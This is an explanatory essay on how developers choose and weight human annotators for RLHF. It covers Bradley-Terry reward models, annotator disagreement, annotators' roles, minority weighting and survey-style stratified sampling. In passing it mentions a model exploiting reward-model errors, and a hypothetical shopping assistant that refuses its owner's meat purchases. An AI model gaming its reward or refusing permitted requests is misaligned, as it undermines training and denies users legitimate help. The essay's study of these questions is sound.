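# Choosing Which People to Ask When Human Judgments Train AI

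## How human judgments train AI, and where the choice of people enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. A developer shows someone two answers to the same request and records which one that person prefers. Training on many thousands of these choices then steers the system towards the kind of answer people picked. The people who choose are called annotators, though some papers call them raters, labelers or teachers.

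Developers work this way because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two replies is better. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is far easier than writing a good reply. AI systems now supply some of the judgments, and Lambert describes the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models as unknown. People are still involved, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

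Someone therefore has to decide which people to ask. A developer might want a sample that mirrors the population, the people whose answers would teach the model most about what different groups want, or a group that covers the range of disagreement. These can be different people, and what happens to a judgment after an annotator gives it helps explain why.

### From a comparison to a changed system

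Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the standard sequence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system. They started with a language model that could only continue text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 requests, and training on these examples taught the model to follow instructions. The contractors also ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

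The team used those comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and outputs a numerical score for the answer. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. The reward model's scores replaced annotators' judgments in this step, including on requests that no annotator had seen.

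The link between preferences and scores is a rule from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that an annotator prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. With equal scores the chance is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73.

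Training uses the rule in reverse, finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 pick the first, the best-fitting difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. A real reward model is fitted to thousands of different pairs at once, usually with a single judgment on each, so it relies on similarities between answers to make up for the limited data on each pair.

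The rule can fit people's choices quite well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic paper, compared the score gaps from a reward model with the choices people made. When the model was trained only on judgments of helpfulness, those choices came very close to the rates the rule predicts. The paper limits this prediction to users whom the crowd workers represent well.

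The effect of a score gap on the system also depends on how strongly developers penalise the language model for drifting too far from where it started. They do this partly because the model might otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, shows that training would ideally multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score and τ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. If the system would at first give two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1, it ends up giving the better-scoring answer 73% of the time when τ is 1 and 98% of the time when τ is 0.25. A weak penalty can therefore make an answer that 27 people in 100 voted against almost the only one the system gives.

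Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization. They still have to choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues show that the method rests on the same Bradley-Terry formula, with the scores implicit in the language model's own probabilities.

### One imaginary annotator

The formula contains a score for each answer but nothing about the person judging. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes every annotator's choices follow the same probabilities. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) call this the single-teacher assumption in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. They observe that three of the founding papers relied on it even though annotators and researchers in those studies disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons.

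Those percentages are historical. The low end comes from OpenAI's work on summaries of online posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The high end comes from Bai and colleagues, whose crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. But the researchers in the summary project agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so it is hard to blame careless annotators. When those researchers had discussed the cases, their agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that much of the disagreement over summaries came from hard comparisons and overlooked details, and that discussion could settle it. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, largely let their workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

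People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that draw on what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Ten people is a tiny sample, but the result is a reason not to read every split vote as a clash of values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotators' responses have no preference behind them, and that some apparent disputes arise because one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6%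 of prompts.

Some disagreement among annotators remains because people want different things. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) therefore treats each annotator as having their own scoring rule. Standard training pools all the annotators' judgments. Researchers sometimes add a rationality parameter, β, for how reliably each annotator picks the higher-scoring answer, but this still assumes that everyone shares one ranking.

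According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the pooled score depends on whom the developer sampled, the assumed model of choice and the loss function that training minimises, so it is not a neutral measure of "human preference". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that, when annotators differ, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the hidden types of annotator behind them; that requires rankings of three or more answers. For example, a 74% vote for an answer might come from a population in which everyone mildly favours it, or from one in which 74% strongly favour it and the other 26% strongly dislike it.

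### Four decisions

Choosing annotators involves several decisions. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) separates selecting annotators from instructing them, checking their work and combining their judgments. Four decisions affect whose views reach the model, and a developer can get one right and another badly wrong.

One choice is who belongs to the annotator pool, meaning everyone available to be asked. Ouyang and colleagues filled theirs with contractors who did well on a screening test of sensitivity to harmful content and agreement with the researchers. Such a test makes the pool more like the researchers. Within a given hiring channel, it may not matter much which annotators are in the pool. When the team trained reward models on the judgments of four-fifths of its annotators, the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for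 the annotators they had trained on. But all of these annotators had passed the same screening, so the experiment does not show how well the models would predict the choices of people OpenAI would not have hired.

The developer also chooses who judges which item. Even if a pool contains ten nurses, the developer may send every medical question to someone else. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes a website built for the project that could give different comparisons to different annotators, so tools for matching people to questions are not new. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together.

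The developer also has to decide how many people judge each item. The summary project usually collected one judgment per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. Taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the two extra judgments could have been used on two other comparisons. With only one judgment per item, though, the developer can't see whether people disagree about it.

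The last step is weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Bai and colleagues gave every comparison they kept the same weight, so people who contributed more comparisons had more influence. Early in the project, roughly 20 prolific workers had produced about 80% of the data, and their tastes dominated though nobody had decided that they should. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that where a text disproportionately affects a minority group, annotators from that group might deliberately be given more weight.

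A developer who reports a diverse workforce has described only the pool of available workers. If the fastest workers judge most of the items, or if each item goes to whoever is online, most of the judgments can come from a much less diverse group.

### Three aims, and one invented population

Each of the three aims needs a definition.

Representativeness is how closely the people asked, after any weighting, match a population on the characteristics that affect their answers. The population has to be named, whether it is a country, the system's users, or everyone the system affects. Matching it on age and sex helps little if the answers depend on something else.

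Informativeness is how much a developer can expect a person's answer to reduce uncertainty about the quantity the developer wants to learn. It depends on both the person and the question, and it changes as answers come in. For example, the thousandth answer from a group of people who all think alike adds very little.

Disagreement coverage is the degree to which the answers collected include the range of views people hold on an item, rare views among them.

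Suppose a population consists of three preference clusters, which are groups of people who tend to judge AI outputs alike, whether or not they share a demographic trait. Cluster A makes up 70% of the population, B 20% and C 10%. When people compare a certain kind of answer with an alternative, they approve of that answer if they choose it. Members of A do so with probability 0.9, members of B with probability 0.5 and members of C with probability 0.1. True approval in the population is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 74%.

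Now let a developer have room for ten annotators.

| Aim | From A | From B | From C | Average approval if all answers count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 7 | 2 | 1 | 74% |
| Informativeness, about each cluster's own approval rate | 3 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| Disagreement coverage | at least 1 | at least 1 | at least 1 | 50% with one from each |

The representative panel matches the population's proportions. The informative panel takes the most people from B because B's answers vary the most, so estimating B's rate takes more people. A and C get equal numbers, although A is seven times as large, because their members are equally predictable. This allocation depends on the quantity being estimated and on the developer having some idea beforehand that B is split. If the developer wanted to learn the approval rate of the whole population, A would get the most places, because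 A's rate accounts for most of the total. Three people are enough for coverage, which doesn't determine how to fill the other seven places unless some views are still missing.

The choice of people affects the AI system through the figures in the last column. In the Bradley-Terry model, 74% gives a score gap of about 1.05 in favour of this kind of answer. At 50% the gap is zero, so the reward model would rate the two kinds of answer as equally good and training would not favour either, even though the population's opinions are the same in both cases. Weighting the clusters' answers in the proportions 70, 20 and 10 brings the average back to 74%, but this only works if every cluster has been asked. If the budget allows three annotators, the closest match to the population is two people from A and one from B, and no weighting can recover the opinion of C.

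Even the faithful 74% is an odd summary, because the pooled score gap of 1.05 is neither the gap for any cluster nor the average across clusters. If each cluster were fitted separately, the gap would be about 2.2 for A, zero for B and −2.2 for C, and their population-weighted average would be 1.32.

A real developer would not have the labels A, B and C, and would have to infer the clusters from answers or guess at them from demographic traits. Even with the labels, B would be hard to interpret. A rate of 0.5 could mean that half of B firmly likes the answer and half firmly dislikes it, in which case one person from B cannot represent both halves. It could also mean that each member of B would choose differently from one day to the next. A method that selects for unpredictable answers would send extra questions to B in either case, but in the second case B's members may have no settled view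 to find. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding responses of that kind or giving them less weight. The developer would have to ask the same people the same question twice to tell the two cases apart.

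## Arguments over what the people asked are there to do

In the invented population above, members of cluster C usually reject a kind of answer that most other people like. A developer could treat a rejection as a mistake, as information about the public or as a vote. Coyne argues that the right treatment depends on the annotators' role, and that developers rarely state that role.

### Extension, evidence and authority

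Annotators may be there to extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Coyne finds this role, called extension, in the InstructGPT paper, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". Under extension, the designers can overrule any annotator who gets their wishes wrong. The best annotators are those who predict the designers' choices most accurately, and a developer has good reason to drop those who often judge differently from the designers.

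Annotators may instead supply evidence, meaning that their answers give developers a reason to change their minds. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, developers should seek people with the relevant knowledge and may leave everyone else out. If it concerns what a community thinks, they need either people who are unusually good at judging their community's views or a sample like an opinion poll's. Coyne treats the poll-like sample as the default, and the people in it need no expertise. Under this scheme, Bai and colleagues used annotators as a source of evidence, because they hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

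Finally, annotators may hold authority, meaning that their answers give the designers a reason to act even if the designers think the answers are wrong, much as a losing party accepts an election result. Taking an annotation job does not by itself give anyone this authority. Coyne suggests that a group can acquire it, and so work as a "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed to let them decide.

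Coyne counts *Jury Learning* (2022) as an example of authority. The method lets a developer choose which groups of annotators determine a classifier's verdict, and in what proportions. The example is doubtful because a developer who picks the jury keeps much of the control that annotators with authority would have. But the paper makes the choice visible and holds that developers are responsible for deciding openly whose voices their systems reflect.

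Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues drew an earlier, partly overlapping distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They separated prescriptive annotation, in which people apply one belief written into the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which people record their own beliefs. Prescriptive annotation is close to extension. Descriptive annotation could serve either a poll or a mini-legislature, because it doesn't specify whether the developer has to act on the results.

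### When agreement is a good sign

Developers often check quality by measuring how often annotators agree. This makes sense under extension, because two annotators who disagree cannot both be right about what the designers want. It also makes sense for questions of fact, though people can agree because they share a misconception.

Checking for agreement is a mistake when people are asked for their community's views. If 74% of a population approves of an answer, two people drawn at random will agree about it only 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²), even if both report their views perfectly. A developer who removes dissenters until agreement reaches 90% makes the data worse. The check is also a mistake when people are asked as an authority, since nobody expects the members of a legislature to vote alike. Coyne similarly concludes that a majority verdict is usually enough for extension and for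 facts, but that a poll should report the percentages. Under authority, the choice of how to combine answers needs a further argument about fairness.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset of posts that annotators had labelled hateful, offensive or normal. Of all disagreement, 42.6% was between "hateful" and "offensive", as one would expect if people draw the line in different places. A model trained on majority labels was right about 80% of the time on posts where annotators agreed and 58% on disputed posts. Training on the spread of annotators' labels instead produced the same drop, and the researchers concluded that the remedy has to come earlier, in the design of the annotation task. A low score on disputed posts is hard to interpret, though, because annotators disagreed about the correct label.

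### Can annotators have authority?

One objection Coyne considers is that "authority" is too grand a word for people comparing chatbot replies, and belongs to parents and legal systems. Coyne replies that the word here means only the ability to give others somewhat binding reasons without claiming to know better. Another objection is that annotators judge whether an answer is harmful or helpful, which looks like reporting a fact. But many instructions are so open, and many cases so hard, that an annotator settles the matter by answering. If the question is which reply someone prefers, there may be no fact to report beyond that preference.

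The most serious objection is that the designers set up the whole process and the annotators answer to them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance. That shows a body can have authority independent of its creator, but an agency usually has some legal protection from the government that created it. A developer that can quietly discard a panel's answers has given the panel no authority. Coyne does warn of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises that experts or the public made a decision while keeping control of it, so that blame for any harm appears to fall on others.

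One argument for giving randomly selected people the right to decide is Alex Guerrero's case for choosing officials by lot, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry. Everyone has the same chance of serving, and the wealthy cannot buy influence by funding campaigns. Cristina Lafont objects that an equal chance of taking part is a poor substitute for taking part. Her objection has some force for annotation, where a few hundred people might stand in for hundreds of millions. A random sample may also be unrepresentative. If a developer draws ten people at random from the invented population, there is a 35% chance that none comes from cluster C.

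How much legitimacy a developer needs may depend on how easily people can avoid its system. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its owner isn't coerced if they can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, but if the assistant has become the standard way to shop, its designers have imposed their values on the owner. This supports public input into dominant systems, but also keeping several differently trained systems available, which would reduce the coercion without any panel.

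Steingrüber and Baum raise two further difficulties. A panel needs rules, such as "one person, one vote", and some of the people affected may reasonably reject those rules. If a panel endorses only what everyone can accept, the result may have too little content to guide a system. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) adds that majorities have often supported discriminatory norms, so a fair procedure does not guarantee a good result.

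### Should minority views count for more than their numbers?

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose principles that protect whoever ends up worst off. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes his requirement that inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and scholars dispute whether these include private corporations.

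To see what a rule of this kind would change in the invented population, suppose the AI system gives the disputed kind of answer with probability p and the alternative otherwise. Members of A get the answer they would have picked with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, members of C with probability 0.9 − 0.8p, and members of B half the time whatever p is. The average across the population is highest, at 74%, when p is 1, but members of C then get their preferred answer only 10% of the time. A developer who wants the least satisfied cluster to do as well as possible would set p to 0.5, which gives every cluster 50%. Compared with setting p to 1, this raises C's rate by 40 percentage points and lowers A's by the same amount, although A has seven times as many people. Some algorithms for choosing annotators apply this kind of rule.

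Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested whether people choose as Rawls expected. Across five studies, they recruited 2,508 participants for a game about harvesting trees, in which some positions in a group were far more productive than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or maximise the total harvest, the option the economist John Harsanyi had predicted people would prefer. In four of the studies, people who did not yet know their own position were more likely to help the disadvantaged, with odds 2.2 to 9.3 times as high as for people who knew. There was no significant effect in the fifth, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with neutral labels. In one study, the researchers then moved some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged into positions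 where that choice would leave them worse off. Of those who had first chosen without knowing their position, 66% kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known.

Rawls's argument supports extra concern for disadvantaged people, who are much easier to identify in a tree-harvesting game than from opinions about AI answers. A rare opinion is at best a rough sign of disadvantage, because the people who hold it might be rich and powerful.

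An argument from affected interests avoids this problem by looking at what each person has at stake. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone an AI system will affect. If a developer cannot ask them all, it could ask a representative subset, let people elect representatives, or let them delegate their say to others. These methods do not in themselves give minorities extra say. But if people's interests are what entitle them to a say, it is far from obvious that everyone's say should be equal, as *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out. When a joke mocks a group, the group's members have more at stake than other people do. They may also notice more. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that people in the group a statement targets often disagree with most annotators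 about whether it is offensive, and may know the context better.

But being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a vote. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) uses Robert Nozick's example of a rejected suitor, who is deeply affected by another person's choice of spouse but has no right to a say in it. The chapter suggests that affected interests matter more to how a decision is made than to who makes it. For annotation, this would mean that a developer should find out what the targeted group thinks, but not necessarily let it decide.

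The main reply to both arguments is that equal persons should count equally. In Peter Singer's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who insists on getting their own way in a shared matter is claiming to be a dictator, and an equal say is the fair compromise between these claims. However, with equal votes the same people can lose every time, as C would on every request of this kind. Thomas Christiano regards such a persistent minority as a failure of equality itself. Iris Marion Young argued that some historically excluded groups need more seats than their numbers would give them, although fixed seats can preserve divisions that people have stopped caring about.

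Weighting removes part of this dispute. If a developer asks extra members of C but weights their answers back to C's 10% share, everyone in the population still counts equally. The egalitarian objection applies only if C's answers count for more than that share.

Rare answers may also be errors. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 hold a rare view and everyone presses the wrong button 5% of the time. About 19 of the 20 will give the rare answer, but so will about 49 of the other 980 by accident, so only 28% of the rare answers will reflect the person's actual view. If the developer asks everyone twice and counts only the people who give the rare answer both times, 88% of them will actually hold the view, provided the slips are independent.

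Real inconsistency can be large, and it does not always cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which is a reason not to presume that a minority group's unusual answers are careless. A developer worried about errors should remove inconsistent answers rather than unpopular ones.

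Asking twice also fails to catch a person who misreads the instructions the same way each time. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, explain each label, and then judge whether the explanations were valid, so that a rare label with a good reason could be kept. This might work less well on moral questions, because people may call a reason invalid when they merely disagree with it.

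### Experts and lay people

For factual questions, the argument for asking experts is mainly that they are more accurate. If three pharmacists are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 97% of the time. Matching that would take about 100 lay people who are each right 60% of the time. If a common misconception lowers lay accuracy to 40%, a majority of 100 will almost always be wrong. These figures illustrate Condorcet's jury theorem, which supporters of democracy often cite because large groups become very reliable when their members are independent and better than chance. Steingrüber and Baum note that these conditions rarely hold in practice, and that the theorem also applies to panels made up only of experts.

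Expertise is harder to establish on questions of value. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and about whether there is a single right answer, so a developer cannot justify asking experts by showing that they are correct. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, concludes that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. Lay people may also know their own interests better than experts do. David Estlund's "demographic objection", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that any test of expertise will probably select people from similar backgrounds who share the same biases.

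Defenders of expert judgment can reply, as Steingrüber and Baum point out, that experts could use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as giving each moral theory a weight and choosing the option with the highest weighted total. But somebody has to set the weights, and people who disagree about morality will probably disagree about the weights too. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgment with public input, at least for some uses. One plausible way to do this is Christiano's division of labour, in which citizens choose the aims and experts work out how to achieve them.

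Experts can also disagree with one another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental health, warns that this disagreement matters even more when a small set of expert judgments can reshape a model. For example, three clinicians from one school of thought may agree on an answer that misrepresents the views of their profession.

### A dose, a joke and an election

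Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, such as accuracy, offensiveness and style, each with its own annotators, instructions and checks. A single process tends to mix roles that conflict. For example, a developer cannot select annotators for agreeing with its staff and then claim they speak independently for the public. The same people can sometimes provide both evidence and authority. People accept a jury's verdict partly because it tends to be right and partly because the court chose the jurors at random.

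Separate processes cost more, and the developer still has to decide what to do when their results conflict, such as when an accurate answer is also offensive. Coyne replies that a single score already contains hidden weights, and that designers, experts or a public panel could set the weights openly. That is an improvement, but someone must still choose which of these groups sets the weights.

The maximum safe dose of a drug is a question of fact. The developer should ask pharmacists or doctors, treat agreement among them as a sign that the answer is right, and give no extra weight to a rare answer unless there is a reason behind it. Doctors can also estimate how much nausea a drug will cause and how many months it will add to a patient's life, but they have no special standing to say whether the patient should accept constant nausea in return for living longer.

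For offensiveness, Coyne recommends evidence about community standards, which leaves open which community to ask. If a joke is about deaf people, a poll of the whole population will mostly record what hearing people think. To learn whether deaf people would find it insulting, the developer has to ask deaf people, and more than a few of them, since they won't all agree. Whether the system should tell the joke anyway is a separate question. A company could reasonably claim some say over how its product talks, while a public panel would have a stronger claim if the product were hard to avoid.

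Coyne's political example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but assigns the choice to authority, because refusing has consequences for democracy. This seems only half right, because a representative panel could vote to withhold a true and important answer, and that would not be a good decision just because the panel was representative. It would be better to treat the winner as a matter of evidence and let the panel decide how the system should handle disputes that facts do not settle, such as how high taxes should be. A random panel has its strongest claim to decide in those disputes. If the system operates in many countries, though, the developer still has to decide whose public the panel represents.

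### Where argument runs out

Several of these recommendations depend on facts that cannot be settled by arguing about roles. If deaf and hearing people rate jokes alike, consulting deaf people may still be a matter of respect, but it will not change the ratings. If their ratings differ, the developer needs to know by how much, and whether deafness predicts the difference better than age or sense of humour. The case for asking lay people about a fact becomes a case against it if they are right 40% of the time rather than 60%, and the developer can only find out which figure is closer by testing them on questions with known answers.

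It is also unclear whether annotators take on the role a developer intends. A developer might ask "Would most people find this offensive?" to get a report on the community's views, or "Should the system be unable to produce this?" to get a decision. Coyne calls for experiments on how much such wording changes people's answers. If it has very little effect, a developer could write perfect instructions for annotators to act as a mini-legislature and still get the results of a poll.

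## What random and stratified samples can estimate

Choosing annotators to report what a population thinks is a polling problem, which survey statisticians have studied for about a century. A developer can use their formulas to calculate how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth, and how that error changes with the number of people asked from each group. But the formulas assume that people are chosen at random, and many annotators are volunteers from online platforms.

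### Four ways to choose 100 people

Suppose a developer asks 100 people one question each to estimate how often the invented population approves of the disputed kind of answer. Cluster A (70% of people) approves 90% of the time, B (20%) approves 50% of the time, and C (10%) approves 10% of the time, so the true approval rate is 74%.

The simplest method is to draw 100 people at random and ignore the clusters. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) works through this case for annotators. On average, the share who approve equals the population's approval rate, p. Its variance (the average squared error) is p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of people asked. With p = 0.74, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is √(0.74 × 0.26/100), or 0.044. About 95 times in 100, the estimate will fall within two standard errors of the truth, so between roughly 65% and 83%. The formula holds whether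 people have fixed opinions or change their minds from day to day, provided each person answers once.

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups and draws a set number of people at random from each. To estimate the population's approval rate, the developer multiplies each group's approval rate by that group's share of the population and adds up the results. The variance of this estimate is the sum of W²s²/m over the groups, where W is the group's share of the population, m is the number of people asked from it, and s is the standard deviation of its answers, a measure of their spread. For yes-or-no answers, s is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's approval rate. This gives 0.3 for A and C and 0.5 for B.

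Proportional allocation gives each group the same share of the sample as it has of the population. Equal allocation takes the same number of people from every group. Neyman allocation sets each group's sample in proportion to W × s, its share of the population times the standard deviation of its answers. This takes more people from groups that are large or divided, which minimizes the variance of the overall estimate. The rule is named after Neyman, who described it in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), but Alexander Chuprov had found it in 1923, according to the lecture notes *Stratified Sampling* (2025).

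| Method | Variance of the overall estimate | People from A, B, C | Standard error, overall | Standard error, C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | p(1 − p)/n | about 70, 20, 10 | 0.044 | about 0.10 |
| Proportional | (sum of Ws²)/n | 70, 20, 10 | 0.035 | 0.095 |
| Neyman | (sum of Ws)²/n | 62, 29, 9 | 0.034 | 0.10 |
| Equal, then weighted | 3 × (sum of W²s²)/n | 33 or 34 each | 0.041 | 0.052 |

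Proportional allocation gives a more precise estimate than simple random sampling because it fixes the number of people drawn from each group. A simple random sample might contain five people from C or fifteen, and the estimate would shift accordingly. Zuev (2013) shows in *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation* that the gain depends on how far apart the groups' averages are. The clusters' averages here are so far apart that a developer would need about 158 people drawn at random to match the precision of 100 drawn proportionally. If the groups were instead two halves of the population with approval rates of 70% and 78%, stratifying would save less than one person in 100.

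Neyman allocation adds very little here, as 95 people chosen that way are about as good as 100 chosen proportionally. The gain will often be small for yes-or-no questions, because s only falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as a group's approval rate moves from 50% to 80%. Zuev also warns that the best allocation for one question is usually wrong for another. Suppose that on another topic A is evenly split, B approves 90% of the time and C 10%. The 62, 29, 9 allocation then gives a standard error of 0.047, which is worse than the 0.045 from proportional allocation. A developer with thousands of different comparisons should probably start from proportional allocation, unless some groups cost much more to reach. In that case the rule in *Stratified Sampling* divides W × s by the square root of the cost per person.

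Equal allocation is useful for learning about the small groups. It nearly halves the error for C, from 0.095 to 0.052, and makes the overall estimate only slightly worse. But the plain average of an equal sample is 50%, with a standard error of 0.038, so a developer who forgot to weight the answers would be 24 points off, and the standard error would not reveal the mistake. Weighting removes that error, so the people asked need not mirror the population, as long as the developer knows which group each person belongs to and weights the answers to match the population.

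### Putting the weights into a reward model

A reward model doesn't report an approval rate, so the weights have to go into its training. Standard training counts every comparison once. The weighted version looks for the scores that maximise

Σ wᵢ × log P(choice i)

where wᵢ is the weight of the person who made choice i, and P(choice i) is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to that choice. Survey statisticians have used this device since the early 1980s, and *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) describes it for logistic regression, the statistical method to which Liu and colleagues reduce a simple reward model. Giving a choice a weight of 2 has the same effect as entering it twice.

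The usual weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. With equal allocation, that is 2.1 for members of A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. These weights change the score gap for the disputed kind of answer from zero back to 1.05, its value in the population. Statisticians often rescale weights so that they add up to the number of people asked, as *A Bayesian Approach to Unit-level Dependent Multi-type Survey Data* (2026) does. Weights that add up to the whole population would make a model's estimates look as certain as if everyone had answered.

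Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested weighting on a classifier of offensive language in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They used 3,000 tweets with 12 labels each and simulated two equally common types of annotator, one of which was more likely to call a tweet offensive. They then deleted half of that type's labels. The more the two types differed, the further the probabilities from models trained on the unbalanced labels were from the population's views. When the researchers restored the balance by duplicating the remaining labels from the underrepresented type, the model's probabilities were about as accurate as with the full set.

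The models' yes-or-no predictions hardly changed throughout the experiment, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the problem. Duplication didn't help with hate speech, which was rarer, except on the tweets that divided annotators most evenly. The experiment also favored weighting, because the researchers knew each simulated annotator's type exactly.

Uneven weights add error, because counting a label twice doesn't add another person's judgment. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. For the equal allocation it is 62 out of 100. This figure is exact for a question that all three clusters answer alike, where the weights have nothing to correct. On the disputed question, the weighted sample is as precise as a random sample of about 117 people, because fixing the number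 of people from each cluster removes more error than the uneven weights add.

Large weights are riskier. If only two of the 100 people come from C, each needs a weight of 5, and C's measured approval can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The effective sample size also falls when a few people supply most of the judgments, as roughly 20 workers did early in Bai and colleagues' project. Suppose 20 people make 50 judgments each, and any two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 judgments then provide as much information as about 169 judgments from different people. The effective sample size would stay below 200 no matter how many more judgments those 20 people made.

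Choosing weights also means choosing what to estimate. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) includes a method that weights each group inversely to the amount of data it supplied, so that every group counts equally whatever its size. In tests on synthetic data, these weights corrected only for the imbalance in the amount of data. When one group's preferences were also harder to learn, that group did better under a method that focused on the group the model served worst than under inverse weighting.

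Researchers can also estimate each group's judgments separately and combine the estimates afterwards. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) does this to rank AI systems by people's votes. Its statistical model gives each system a baseline score plus adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The last step averages over groups in census proportions, so disagreement between groups remains visible until then.

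Developers seem to do little of this. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) say in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* that machine-learning researchers "typically don't" correct unrepresentative samples, partly because large projects collect about three labels per item, and three people cannot represent a population. Weights can still work across a whole dataset, because a reward model pools similar items, but only if the developer spreads each group's annotators over all the topics. If members of C judge only recipes, the model cannot learn what they think of jokes, however their answers are weighted.

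### Learning the spread from a first wave

Neyman allocation requires the spread of answers in each group, which the developer doesn't know before asking anyone. The usual solution is to ask in two waves. The developer might first ask ten people from each cluster, estimate each s from their answers, and then use those estimates to divide the other 70 places. If the estimates matched the true values of s, about 51 of these places would go to A, 19 to B and none to C, which already has its share.

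However, a small first wave can badly mislead the developer. There is a 35% chance that all ten people from A approve. Their answers then have no spread, so the rule samples nobody else from A, even though A makes up 70% of the population. The developer would conclude that A's approval rate is 100%, and the overall estimate would average about 81%. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) identifies the same failure in experiments that compare two treatments.

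Even without a zero, noise in the first wave can add more error than the better allocation removes. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, calculated when an equal split between two treatments would have been better. With a first wave of 20 people and normally distributed outcomes, an equal split was better whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 people, the range narrowed to 0.81 to 1.23. Yes-or-no answers aren't normally distributed, but two groups with approval rates of 50% and 80% have a ratio of 1.25, so the ratios for many real groups would fall in or near that range.

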